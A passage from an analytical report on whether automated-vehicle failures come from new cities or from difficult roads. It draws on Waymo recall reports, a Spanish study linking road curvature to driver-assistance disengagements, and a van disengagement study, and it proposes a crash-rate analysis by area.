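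A closed ramp is the road equivalent of the blocked corridor discussed earlier, and only a map that included the day's closures would show it. Both places were also among Waymo's longest-served areas, so a ranking of cities by novelty would have put them among the least likely places for failures.

Weather caused the most serious failure in a new city. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, its longest shutdown. Location mattered, because Waymo's interim fix changed its maps to keep cars away from places where flooding is likely. Street layout wasn't the cause, so a network of streets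 and junctions would not have helped predict this failure, though a map with elevations and drainage might have.

Waymo's cars have also illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5, 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. But School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software, and that a television station found at least six cases in Atlanta. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the Austin incidents and has not yet determined a probable cause. Austin and Atlanta are both newer cities for Waymo, so lack of local experience could have contributed, although a stopped bus with its sign out presents much the same problem on a grid as on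 a winding street.

None of these four failures came from an unusual street network in a new city, but such failures may still occur. Waymo may find them in testing and avoid those streets, and minor ones, such as a car hesitating at an odd junction, would not lead to a recall. Waymo's cars have also driven far more in Phoenix and the Bay Area than in the newer cities, so they have had more chances to fail there.

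### Other operators and particular roads

Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and Wayve also run or test automated cars in several cities, and comparing the companies would help to separate difficult cities from unfamiliar ones. A city where every company did badly would probably be hard, but if each company did badly where it was newest, novelty would be the better explanation. A search found no crash rates by city from any of the four. NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate unless it publishes its mileage.

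Disengagements, in which an automated system hands over control of the vehicle or a person takes it, are more common than crashes and can be traced to particular stretches of road. California requires companies that test there to report them, but the definition is loose, and companies differ so much that comparing places is nearly impossible. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of those reports that found disengagement rates from 0.0002 to 3 per mile.

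A road test in Spain avoided this problem by driving the same cars over many kinds of road. López, Moll and colleagues, in *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, used a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan. Both have driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises, so they are much less capable than a driverless taxi. The researchers divided 159 km of rural road near Valencia into 33 segments, drove each car both ways along them, and recorded the share of each segment over which the system stayed active.

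Their main structural measure was the curvature change rate, which adds up the angles of all the bends in a segment and divides by its length:

CCR = Σ|γᵢ| / L

The curvature change rate is the total angle a road turns through per kilometer, measured in gons, of which there are 400 in a full circle. A kilometer of road with ten bends of 36 degrees each has a rate of 400 gon/km, whether the bends go left or right. On segments below 100 gon/km, the systems were on for more than 90% of the distance. Above 400 gon/km, the model's median estimate of that share was under 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 37%. The complete model also included the average radius of the bends, the length of the straights and the shape of the hills. It accounted for 83% of the variation, but only the curvature change rate had a clear effect.

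This is one of the strongest relationships between a structural measure and performance on real roads, and planners can calculate the measure from a map. But only two of the 33 segments exceed the 400 gon/km threshold, so the threshold is based on very little data. The researchers also tested their model by withholding random measurements instead of whole segments. Each segment supplied about four measurements, so the model had nearly always seen the same stretch of road before. Like withholding single robot runs in a building, this test gives little evidence of how well the model would work on new roads.

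Speed may account for much of the effect. The systems switch off below 65 km/h, and both of the most winding segments have a limit of 70 km/h. On one of them, the average bend has a radius of about 100 meters. Taking it at 65 km/h would push the occupants sideways with about a third of the force of gravity, so a car that slowed to a comfortable speed would lose its assistance. López and colleagues left the speed limit out of their model because it was correlated with the shape of the road, so the model can't separate their effects. This hardly matters to an owner who only wants to know where the system will switch off, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the threshold to a car without a minimum speed.

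The result concerns how difficult the roads were rather than how new they were to the systems, because the researchers didn't know what roads either manufacturer had used in development. The share of the distance driven with the system on did not differ significantly between the two cars. The newer car seemed to cope slightly better above about 300 gon/km, but with only two cars, this could be due to any difference between them.

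Seegert and colleagues repeatedly tested one research van on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and a short stretch of highway. The van ran a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In 26 rides over four days, it covered 236 km and had 30 disengagements, or about one every 8 km.

| Main cause | Disengagements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | Losing track of objects, misreading traffic lights |
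| Planning | 8 | Getting stuck behind parked vehicles |
| Safety driver | 6 | Taking over when the van was driving safely |
| Hardware | 3 | Losing the connection between software and vehicle |
| Localization | 1 | Position estimate off by about 2 meters on the highway |

At least nine of the 30 disengagements had nothing to do with the road, because they were due to hardware or an overcautious driver. Most of the others involved things that a street map leaves out, such as parked cars. The map could still help predict where disengagements were more likely, because they were concentrated at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects. But the 26 rides followed nearly the same route, and six had no disengagements while others had as many as three. If disengagements occurred at random at the average rate, about eight rides would have had none, so we can't predict from the layout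 which rides would go badly.

Researchers could apply the same idea to Waymo's data, which could provide hundreds of data points instead of five, all from the same company's cars. Besides its city totals, Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven in each small area of a city and the identification numbers of its crash reports. Where those reports give a precise enough location, researchers could calculate a crash rate for each area and compare it with the curvature, intersections and visibility of the streets there. Fitting the relationship in four cities and testing it in the fifth would show whether it holds in a new place. Comparing areas Waymo has served for years with similar areas it has just added would also begin to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, provided the software version was the same in both.
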